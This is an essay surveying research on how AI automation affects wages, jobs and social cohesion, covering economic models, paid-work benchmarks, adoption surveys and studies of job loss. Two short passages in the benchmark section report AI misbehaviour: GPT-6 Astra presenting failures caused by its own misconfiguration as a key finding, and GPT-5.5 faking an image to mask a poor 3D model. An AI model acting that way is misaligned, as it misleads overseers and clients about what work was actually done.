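In practice, the extra output would push the price down, and customers would get part of the gain. If customers wanted only three units an hour at any price, three workers would be enough and the other seven would have to look for other work.

Now suppose a machine can do the tenth task for $15 an hour. No employer will pay a person more than that for the same work, so pay drops from $200 to $15, less than the $20 workers earned before any automation. If the machine costs $60 an hour instead, pay drops to $60, which is still three times what it was at the start. Workers' pay reflects the value of the whole product until a machine can do the last task, and then it depends on the cost of the machine.

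Competition would also bring the price of the product down to about what the machine costs. With wages at $15 an hour and the product at $15 a unit, an hour's pay would buy a whole unit, up from a tenth of one at the start. Workers could therefore end up better off on lower pay if most of what they buy gets cheaper in the same way, though their rent might not.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. The tasks that people still do then limit total output, as in Amdahl's law, however fast machines do the rest. Economists call such tasks *weak links*.

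This helps explain why computers have changed economic growth so little. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desk computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, while its user is nowhere near that much more productive. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. Giving machines more tasks contributed much more to growth than improving the machines used for the same tasks. The estimate is rough because the economists asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year.

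If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in one economic model is only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes weak links, the unautomated tasks that limit output. The slower projection assumes that weak links will disappear about as quickly as they have in the past, but general AI models that improve across many tasks together could remove many of them at about the same time.

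### Why wages could fall before machines do everything

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of figures takes very little, while walking over rough ground takes a lot, though people do it without thinking. As computing power grows, machines can do more demanding tasks, much as the water rises in Hanson's landscape.

Wages then depend on the share of tasks that machines can do, *Φ*, and on how much machinery there is per worker, *K*. For an elasticity of 0.5, and with units chosen so that one machine does as much of a task as one worker, their formulas simplify to

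*output per worker = 1 / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²)*

*wage = (1 − Φ)² × (output per worker)²*

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 4 machines per worker | Wage with 9 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At first wages rise, because machines are plentiful and people can concentrate on the tasks that still need them. Later wages fall, because so many people crowd into the few remaining tasks that one more worker adds little. With four machines per worker, the wage returns to its starting level when machines can do 80% of tasks. Beyond that point, some people go back to tasks that machines can do, and they earn no more than it would cost to use a machine instead. By then, output per worker is five times its starting level, but the increase goes to the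 owners of the machines.

With nine machines per worker, the wage peaks later and higher. Wages therefore depend on how fast investment grows relative to automation, and Korinek and Suh simulated several scenarios. If firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages keep rising roughly in line with output. If machines become able to do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation. If it takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth simulation, a burst of automation leaves many tasks that are hard to automate. Wages also collapse in this case, but start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up.

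Long-run wages depend on whether some human tasks will always be too complex for machines. Korinek and Suh point out that the human brain has finite computing power, which suggests a limit to how complex those tasks can be. If there is a limit, wages eventually collapse however much people save and invest. Scarce minerals or land also hurt wages, because they hold back investment. When Korinek and Suh added such a resource to their slowest scenario, wages peaked after about ten years, even though some tasks always remained for people. Automating research can raise wages again after a collapse, because it makes everything more productive.

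Automation also requires investment in machines. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, note that part of the money comes from workers' savings, which shrink if automation cuts workers' income. Automation could therefore undermine its own financing until the owners of machines and AI save enough to pay for the rest. Edhan and Hellman call this point *breakaway*.

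Average pay among people still in work can hide a fall in total labour income. In one model, a job survives as long as at least one of its core tasks needs a person. Near full automation, total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs survive, even as average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that machines can do every task given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Pascual Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, distinguishes two kinds of work. To keep growing, an economy needs more *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy or advancing science, but not more *supplementary* work, which might include hospitality and literature.

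In one economic model, machines eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. A worker's wage then equals the cost of the computing power she saves. If an AI system would need $15 of computing to do an hour of her work, she earns $15 for that hour. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, but only because they do it for less than the computing would cost.

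Pay therefore stops growing with the economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. If replacing a person takes as much computing as the highest estimate, the work of ten billion people is equivalent to 10²⁸ operations a second. If the world's computers performed 10³⁰, labour's share of income would be about 1%, and it would approach zero as computing grew further.

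A tiny share of an enormous economy can still be a good income. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI could do everything:

1. Suppose a small, representative group of workers moves to a zone without AI and produces things in the old way. (*Thought experiment*)
2. They produce as much per person there as people did before. (*Assumes that they need nothing but their own labour*)
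3. If that were more than they earn outside, moving them would raise the economy's total output. (*Assumes that workers earn what they add to output*)
4. A competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so moving them can't raise output. (*Assumption about markets*)
5. Wages outside the zone are therefore at least as high as they were before AI. (*Conclusion*)

Step 2 is the weakest because the zone would need land and energy, and the owners of data centres might outbid it for both. Restrepo acknowledges this problem, though he expects AI to make such resources more plentiful. The conclusion is also about total wages, so some people could lose badly while others gain.

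How suddenly workers lose pay depends on what limits automation. If the methods exist but computing is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages change without sudden jumps. If computing is plentiful but the methods are missing, each discovery can cut pay suddenly. In that case, a worker loses most when machines become able to do the last of the tasks her skills cover, because she has no other tasks to move to.

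### Physical work as a limit

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, doubt that machines will take over physical work nearly as fast as office work. They divide the economy into *intelligence* tasks, which people can do remotely, and *physical* tasks, which need a person or machine on site. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, even though they take a lot of thought. AI can write better lessons, but pupils still need a classroom and a teacher to keep order, so each further improvement in the lessons adds less. Kording and Marinescu call this effect *intelligence saturation*.

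In one economic model, physical work has a weight of 0.2 in total output and an elasticity of substitution with intelligence of 0.6, a figure borrowed from labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the economy starts with equal amounts of physical work and intelligence, unlimited intelligence multiplies output by at most about 11. If physical work has a weight of 0.35, the limit is about 5.

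In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, wages first rise and then fall, because people who lose office work crowd into physical jobs. This is weak evidence that wages will fall, since they chose the weight of 0.2 and one other value to illustrate that pattern. With the higher weight, wages rise throughout. Wages also rise and then level off, without falling, if the stock of AI doubles every six months while machines take over all intelligence tasks within five years.

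Under the model's assumptions, automation can lower wages only if a growing share of workers does physical jobs, so that share is worth watching. More tools, vehicles and buildings could support wages by making those workers more productive. In the simulation, doubling this physical capital raised the highest wage that workers reached.

Much of the outcome depends on how quickly robots improve. Kording and Marinescu report that the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and that the decline is slowing, while the price of a given AI task halves roughly every six months. If robots began to improve as fast as software, physical work would stop being a limit, and Restrepo's model would describe the outcome better.

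### What people might keep

People might keep some tasks even if machines could do every task better. The economist Daniel Susskind calls the steady advance of machines into human work "task encroachment". He sees three possible limits to it: comparative advantage, people's preferences and their moral beliefs.

Comparative advantage means being *relatively* better at something. Suppose that in an hour a machine can translate 100 letters or give ten haircuts, while a person can translate one letter or give one haircut. The machine is better at both, but it gives up ten translations for each haircut, while the person gives up only one. If machines are scarce, it makes sense for them to translate while people cut hair. People would then have work, but it might not pay enough to live on. If a machine costs $2 an hour, its haircuts cost 20 cents each, and no customer has to pay a person more than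 that. Susskind accepts that wages for such work could be very low. Restrepo adds that machines will do bottleneck tasks too, because a growing economy needs more of that work than a fixed number of people can supply.

People's preference for human work offers workers better protection. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, yet people still watch humans play, because they care about who achieves something as well as what is achieved. They may also value a chair more because somebody made it by hand, or want comfort from someone who can feel what they feel. But this demand is easy to overestimate. For example, many shoppers who used to deal with a friendly cashier turned out to want only their groceries. Restrepo doubts that patients would insist on a human therapist if they could have the equivalent of a team of the world's best therapists at any hour.

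Some people also believe that humans *ought* to do certain tasks, such as sentencing criminals or deciding to fire a weapon. How long this belief keeps those tasks from being automated depends on the reason for it. People who want human judges because they make better decisions will lose that reason once machines decide better. Others think only a person can take responsibility for punishing another person, which is a reason to keep human judges however good machines become. But even they may waver if human judges keep making mistakes that machines would avoid.

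Korinek and Suh's model includes "nostalgic jobs", which are reserved for people. If society reserved even 5% of tasks this way, labour would stay scarce as long as there were more than 19 machines per worker, and wages could keep rising with investment. This assumes that demand for this work grows as the economy does. If people always spent 5% of their income on things that only other people could provide, the providers would earn about 5% of national income however large it became. But if people wanted only a limited number of concerts and sermons, labour's share would shrink towards zero as the economy grew.

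## How much paid work AI can do and how much it does

Korinek and Suh's wage formula starts from the share of tasks that machines can do. Researchers have tried to measure that share by giving AI models real paid work and having people judge the results. In 2026 the best scores ranged from about 16% to more than 80%, depending on the test. Researchers need other evidence, such as surveys and payrolls, to find out how much work employers give to AI.

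### Three tests of paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of AI models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that people do mostly at a computer. OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write the tasks based on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's work with the models', without labels to show which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested in 2025, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

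*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 whole freelance projects, collected mostly by paying freelancers on the platform Upwork for samples of past work. In one project, a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. In another, a tree-care company needs a 60-second animated advertisement. Three evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's. The project counts as automated if most of them think that the AI's version is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it.

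In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, successfully completed 2.5% of freelance projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* put the figure at 16.1%. Part of the gain came from a better set-up, which gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised their work as a demanding client would.

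Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee, and it got one attempt. The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in a second round in November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. No model met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

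| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work tested | Single tasks from 44 occupations | Freelance projects of 23 kinds | Epoch AI's own work |
| What a score of 50% means | The AI matches or beats a professional in half of the comparisons | A client would accept the AI's work on half of the projects | The AI's work meets half of the requirements on average |
| High score in 2026 | 83% (March) | 15.8% (July) | 82% (November) |

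### Why the scores are so far apart

The percentages measure different things. Fable 5.2 met 82% of Epoch AI's requirements but finished no task to the standard for employees, so an all-or-nothing score would have been zero. The unmet requirements can be the important ones. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

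GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI with a professional, so the gap between their results must have other causes. One is that they test different kinds of work. Much of GDPval consists of documents, slides and spreadsheets, while the Remote Labor Index has a lot of 3D design, architecture, video and audio. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed about 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI's submissions, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%, and missing parts in 35.7%, including eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes.

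Some of these problems are easy to fix, so a low score can improve quickly without any new training. More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 made for GDPval contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to convert its pages to images and inspect them before submitting its work, and gave it other formatting advice. The squares disappeared, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points.

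The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are also longer, taking a person a median of 11.5 hours, compared with five hours for the 220 GDPval tasks. Models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks, but in the Remote Labor Index their success rate did not fall as projects got longer, so length can't explain much of the low score. The Center for AI Safety points out that models can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet fail at work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

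Missing context makes office work harder for models. Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, and GPT-5 did worse. In Epoch AI's test, models also had to find much of what they needed, as a new employee would. This difficulty is mostly absent from the Remote Labor Index because each freelancer supplied the brief and files needed for the project.

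Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index includes work that requires talking to clients or colleagues. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* lists meetings and building trust with clients over time among the parts of a job that self-contained projects miss. GDPval could include an event planner's budget but not her negotiation with the hotel. An AI could therefore score 100% on either test without being able to do all of her job.

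AI is also unreliable as a judge of this work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about the overall success rate of earlier models. The judge then estimated that GPT-5.5 had succeeded on 17.9% of projects, but people accepted only 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. Companies that use AI to check AI may therefore overestimate how much they have automated.

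### What checking the work costs

A model that often fails can still save time if people can check its work quickly. In GDPval a task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes. Suppose she uses the attempt if it is good enough, which happens with probability *w*, and otherwise does the whole task herself. The average time is then

*model's time + 109 + (1 − w) × 404 minutes*

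| Chance that the attempt is good enough | Average time | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 464 minutes | 0.87 |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 1.12 |
| 80% (hypothetical) | 194 minutes | 2.1 |
| 100% (hypothetical) | 114 minutes | 3.6 |

GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the professional but saved her only about 11% of her time. Using GPT-4o would have slowed her down. Even a perfect model would make the work only 3.6 times as fast if she kept spending 109 minutes on each review. She could review faster with practice, or check only a sample, but the formula leaves out the harm from serious mistakes she misses. Of the GPT-5 attempts that lost to a professional's work, experts rated roughly 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong if used.

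Computing for AI can also cost more than a freelancer. The Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 a budget of up to $150 per project, while the median project had cost $200 when a person did it. If every attempt used the full budget and 15.8% succeeded, each acceptable project would cost about $950 in computing alone. Clients can greatly reduce this cost by giving AI only the kinds of work it is good at. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks, and they expect the benefits of AI to become even more uneven across the economy.

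### How far employers have adopted AI

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a bank as one business each, which helps explain why more than half of employees use AI but only a quarter of businesses do. Some employees probably also use it without their employer's knowledge.

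Profits have changed less. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies said AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. This is a crude measure, because managers may not know what caused a small change in profit, and competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers.

These surveys don't distinguish automation from augmentation. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, tries to separate the two. It counts a conversation as automation if the user delegates the task, and as augmentation if the user learns from Claude or works through the task with it. In the September 2025 report, automation made up 49% of conversations in the Claude app and augmentation 47%. By November, augmentation was ahead again, 52% to 45%. Among businesses that had built Claude into their own software, 77% of use was automation.

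The contrast suggests that delegation becomes the norm once a company has designed a process around AI. But the index covers only one company's customers and records only what happens in the conversation. A user who delegates a report may rewrite it afterwards. Another may delegate a task that nobody would have done without AI, so no person loses work.

### What happened to programmers' output

The effects of heavy AI use are clearer in programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double. The company did not later reverse a larger share of them, so the increase does not seem to have come from obviously faulty code. But developers under orders to double their output can also split one change into two,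 so the number of pull requests is a doubtful measure of how much useful work they did.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked further along the process. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Amdahl's law shows how both can be true. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, releases would rise by 30% if coding had taken about 36% of the total time:

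*1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3*

This is only an illustration, since 180% is the largest increase found and more activity doesn't necessarily mean faster work. Still, it is consistent with a bottleneck in design, review and testing, which AI could relieve later.

Downloads of the software did not rise as much as releases. Some of the new programs may serve a few people well, but others probably have little value, so even the 30% increase in releases may overstate the economic gain.

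### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that US white-collar employment was 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The report names AI as a possible cause.

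The fall of 700,000 is a count of jobs, but the 1.5 million gap also depends on how fast white-collar work would otherwise have grown. If 50 million white-collar jobs grew by 1.4% a year for seven years instead of 1.0%, there would be 1.5 million more of them at the end. A small error in the assumed growth rate could therefore account for the whole gap.

The timing also makes AI unlikely to explain the whole fall in hiring. In April 2023 GPT-4 was a month old, and two and a half years later the best agent could complete only 2.5% of freelance projects. Companies had other reasons to stop hiring in 2023, including higher interest rates and, at many technology firms, heavy hiring during the pandemic. AI could still have contributed by making existing staff more productive, or by making managers reluctant to fill posts they expected to automate. A better test would compare similar firms that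 adopted AI at different times, or check whether hiring fell most in occupations whose tasks AI could already do.

Layoff announcements are weak evidence too. Fortune reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because investors would rather hear about automation than weak sales. The count also misses vacancies that companies left unfilled. As for jobs gained, Goldman Sachs estimated that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend.

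Young people suffer most when employers stop hiring. Transformer notes that new employees learn a profession by doing its routine tasks, which are also the tasks that companies are most likely to give to AI. A law firm that stops hiring juniors saves money now but may have nobody to promote in ten years. The firm won't need senior lawyers if AI can do their work by then, but otherwise there will be too few people who can check the AI's work.

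### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it to electricity and the internet, which eventually transformed most work. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building useful products with them and getting people to use those products. Laboratories can speed up invention, but adoption depends on how quickly people, organisations and laws change. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI.

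The figures on use mostly support the view that AI adoption is slow. Few employees use AI every day, the number of companies where it affects profits has not grown, and programmers release only somewhat more software than before. Patwardhan and colleagues also accept that adoption has historically been slow, and give this as a reason to test what models can do instead of waiting for economic statistics.

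Abilities have improved much faster. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in about eight months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long tasks that involve several computer programs, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but adds that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

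Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all this, since their argument is about adoption. The stronger reply is that AI may be easier to adopt than earlier technologies were. A factory owner who wanted electric motors had to rebuild the factory, but a company can give an agent like GPT-6 Astra a login to the programs its employees already use. Adoption could also speed up suddenly once models reach the standard employers require. In a small example from Hong and colleagues, Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

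The historical comparison is still useful for work where people rather than equipment cause the delay. A hospital that buys an AI system has to decide who is responsible for its errors, however easy the system is to access. But slow adoption up to 2026 is weak evidence of what employers will do with AI that they can trust with whole projects, because such AI hardly existed before then.

### What a gradual path would look like

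One way to define gradual automation is that occupations shrink slowly enough for employers to avoid mass layoffs. If a career lasts 40 years and an occupation has equal numbers of workers of every age, about 2.5% of them retire each year. Employers could shrink the occupation at that rate by hiring nobody. Workers also leave for other jobs, so it could shrink somewhat faster, but only if those jobs exist. The thresholds below are rough and aren't based on an established theory.

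| Measure | In 2026 | Gradual path | Sudden path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 15.8% | AI masters one kind of project after another over many years | AI masters most kinds within a year or two |
| US employees who use AI daily | 16% | Up by a few percentage points a year | More than half within two years |
| Companies reporting an effect on profit | 37% | Slow growth, at different times in different industries | A jump in most industries together |
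| Occupations exposed to AI | Weak hiring | Losses of up to about 2.5% a year | Large layoffs in many occupations at once |

By this standard, employment was still changing gradually in late 2026. A loss of 700,000 white-collar jobs over three and a half years is about 200,000 a year, or 0.4% of the 50 million in the earlier example. Individual occupations may have shrunk much faster.

The Remote Labor Index suggests the opposite. Its best score doubled about every three months in the eight months after the test's release. At that pace it would reach 100% around March 2027, and at half that pace around November 2027. Progress will probably slow before then, because models tend to succeed at the easiest projects first and some of the early gains came from better tools. But even a rise to 50% would give clients a reason to try AI first on many kinds of freelance work. This would affect freelancers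 sooner than employees, because clients can stop hiring freelancers without laying anyone off.

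## How losing work affects social ties, health and voting

Evidence about people who lost their jobs when a factory closed or bought robots suggests that losing work can weaken social cohesion, meaning the ties, trust and willingness to cooperate that hold a society together, even when the machines involved are far from intelligent. The evidence about AI is much weaker, because AI has not been doing paid work for long enough for its effects on marriages, death rates or elections to be clear.

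### Four parts of social cohesion

Nobody can measure social cohesion directly, but researchers can measure several of its parts:

| Part | Possible measure | What work contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | How often people talk to others, including people unlike themselves | Colleagues and customers |
| Trust | Surveys about neighbours, the government or democracy | Experience that effort brings a fair return |
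| Membership | Participation in clubs, churches and charities | Money for fees, and standing among the other members |
| Shared institutions | Voting, newspaper reading, use of libraries | A reason to care about public decisions |

Club membership, trust in government and voter turnout don't always change together. A town's clubs may be full while its people distrust the government, and angry voters may turn out in large numbers.

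Besides providing income, work structures the day and gives people standing among others who know what they do. It also puts them in contact with people they did not choose, which is easy to undervalue. *A mixed methods case study exploring the impact of membership* quotes a retired member of a community club who had made only a few real friends at work but still missed the daily chatter in the kitchen.

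### Agar's argument about service jobs

The philosopher Nicholas Agar worries that losing work would reduce contact between people who would otherwise avoid one another. In an essay for Project Syndicate, he starts from the idea that humans need company but are suspicious of strangers. Even students who say they like a diverse college tend to stick with people like themselves. He argues that work is the only place where they have to get along with people who look, sound and behave differently.

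Service jobs extend this involuntary mixing to customers. An Uber passenger has a reason to be polite to an immigrant driver because he will rate her, and she may enjoy the conversation. A software engineer in San Francisco at least sees the clerk who sells him lunch, and may later vote for a higher minimum wage because he can picture who would get it. Driverless cars and shops without cashiers would end both encounters. Agar thinks governments may eventually need to subsidise less efficient human work, as they subsidise renewable energy.

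Agar's concern makes economic sense. A shop that removes its cashiers saves their wages, but the loss of contact affects the whole city, so the owner has little reason to consider it. His claim that this contact creates sympathy is weaker. He offers no measurements, and he mentions that people were already discussing a growing divide between San Francisco's technology workers and the people who serve them. That divide grew while nearly every shop still had clerks. A few words at a till may create little sympathy compared with months of cooperation between colleagues. Researchers could test whether contact with cashiers matters by comparing attitudes in neighbourhoods whose shops removed them at different times.

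### Marienthal, a village without work

The classic study of a community that lost its work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people that depended on one textile factory until it shut down around 1930. According to *The Marienthal Study*, from the Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria, researchers from Vienna studied the village between November 1931 and May 1932, when unemployment affected about three-quarters of its families. Marie Jahoda wrote the main text of the resulting book, *Marienthal* (1933), with contributions from Hans Zeisel and Paul Lazarsfeld.

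Marcus recounts in *Austria* that the Social Democratic leader Otto Bauer suggested the study to settle a debate about whether long unemployment made workers revolutionary or apathetic.

The researchers expected the villagers to resent observers, so they made themselves useful by distributing clothes, setting up a medical service and running gymnastics and sewing classes. They took notes on what they saw and also collected figures that did not depend on impressions. When reports of what children ate at school contradicted one another, they counted the lunches. Parents packed plenty just after the unemployment money arrived, and the children went hungry in the days before the next payment.

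The answer to Bauer's question was apathy. Lazarsfeld (1932), in *An unemployed village*, reported that people had far more free time but borrowed only half as many books from the free library. They did not read even free newspapers, and they left political organisations even though these had stopped charging them a fee. They also denounced one another to the authorities more often each year. Their children asked for Christmas presents worth 1.50 schillings on average, compared with 4 schillings for children from villages with less unemployment.

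Membership, trust and the use of shared institutions all declined, but it is hard to tell whether the cause was lack of work or lack of money, because unemployment relief shrank the longer a person was out of work. Lazarsfeld sorted the villagers into three groups by attitude. The "unbroken", 14% of the population, averaged 34 schillings a month in income. The "resigned", 47%, averaged 30, and the "broken", 39%, averaged 23.

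The researchers also had no data from a similar village with a working factory to compare with Marienthal's, except for the Christmas lists. Lazarsfeld wanted further studies of places where unemployed people lived alongside people with jobs.

### Job loss in a generation of joiners

The sociologists Brand and Burgard (2008) later made such a comparison in the United States in *Job Displacement and Social Participation*. They used a survey that had followed 1957 Wisconsin high school graduates for more than 45 years, and compared people who had lost a job through layoffs, restructuring or a closure with people who never had. Because the survey tracked the same people over time, they could also check how socially involved the workers had been before they lost their jobs.

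The University of Michigan's *Burgard and Brand's work finds social toll for job layoffs* reports that, among the 4,373 people studied, a single layoff made a worker 35% less likely to be involved in the community. It also reports that workers who had kept their jobs were 1.2 to 1.5 times as likely to take part in various community activities. This implies that laid-off workers were 17% to 33% less likely to take part, so the 35% figure is at the high end. Involvement fell most in youth and community groups, followed by church groups and charities. Workers who lost a job between the ages of 35 and 53 were still less involved in their sixties, even if they had found new work.

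Brand and Burgard found that the fall in income and mental well-being after a job loss explained very little of the withdrawal, so money doesn't seem to be the main reason. Jennie Brand's explanation is that people contribute to a community when they feel it treats them fairly, and a layoff breaks that understanding. Social standing may matter too. People who lost their jobs between the ages of 53 and 64 did not withdraw, perhaps because they could describe themselves as retired.

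If this is right, paying people generously for lost work may not bring them back to their clubs. But the study covers one generation in one state, and Americans of that generation were unusually keen on joining groups. Participation can also fall with age, whether or not a person loses a job. In *Social Participation Across Midlife and Later Life*, Vogelsang (2020) identified five typical paths of participation between the ages of 35 and 71 in the same survey. Participation fell in most of them, largely because people met friends and exercised in groups less often. Job loss can therefore explain only the difference in participation between workers who lost jobs and those who did not.

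### How researchers isolate the effect of robots

Marienthal's factory closed, and Brand and Burgard's workers lost their jobs for all sorts of reasons. To study automation itself, researchers have to separate it from foreign competition and from the general decline of industrial towns. Most American studies use a method that Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, applied to 722 *commuting zones*, areas within which people live and work. They calculated each zone's exposure to robots as

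*exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)*

Suppose that robots per thousand workers rise by 10 in car making, by 1 in textiles and not at all elsewhere:

| Town | Jobs in car making | Jobs in textiles | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | None | 3.0 |
| B | None | 30% | 0.3 |
| C | 5% | 5% | 0.55 |

Towns A and B depend equally on manufacturing, so a decline in manufacturing alone should hurt both. If robots cause the harm, A should do worse than B.

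Acemoglu and Restrepo used each area's mix of industries in 1970, before the robots arrived. They measured the growth of robots in five European countries where robots were more common, rather than in the United States, since an American industry might buy robots because it was struggling. They also accounted for imports from China. Within manufacturing, robots tended to spread most in industries where Chinese imports grew least, which makes their effects easier to tell apart. Finally, they checked that the exposed areas had not already been falling behind between 1970 and 1990.

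Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a US area's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%. The national estimates were smaller, at 0.2 points and 0.42%, because other areas benefited from cheaper goods. Detroit's exposure was about nine robots per thousand workers higher than that of West Palm Beach, Florida. At the local rate, this implies a fall in the share of people in work about 3.5 percentage points larger in Detroit.

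National job losses were modest. Brookings' *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution* cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of 420,000 to 720,000 manufacturing jobs lost from 1990 to 2014. The social effects come from the concentration of these losses in particular places, where local shops and builders also lost business because factory workers had less to spend.

The method can still give wrong results if something else harmed the same industries in Europe and America at the same time. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the most likely alternatives but could not test all of them.

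### Marriage and divorce

In *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2021) used the same method with census surveys from 2005 to 2016. They report that an increase in exposure of one standard deviation, a common unit for how much areas differ, raised divorces by 9% and the number of unmarried couples living together by 10%. Marriages fell by 1%, which could be due to chance. The overall birth rate did not change, but married women had fewer children and unmarried women had more.

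The likely reason is that robots hurt men's earnings and employment more than women's. The economist Gary Becker thought that couples gain less from marriage when they earn similar amounts, because they benefit less from dividing up paid work and housework. The sociologist William Julius Wilson thought that men without good jobs are less attractive as husbands. Robots both narrowed the economic gap between men and women and left men worse off, so these data can't separate the two explanations.

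It is also unclear how much of this is a loss of cohesion. Unmarried couples have ties too, and some women may have left bad marriages once they depended less on a husband's wage. The finding still shows that changes in factory work can affect family life.

### Injuries and deaths

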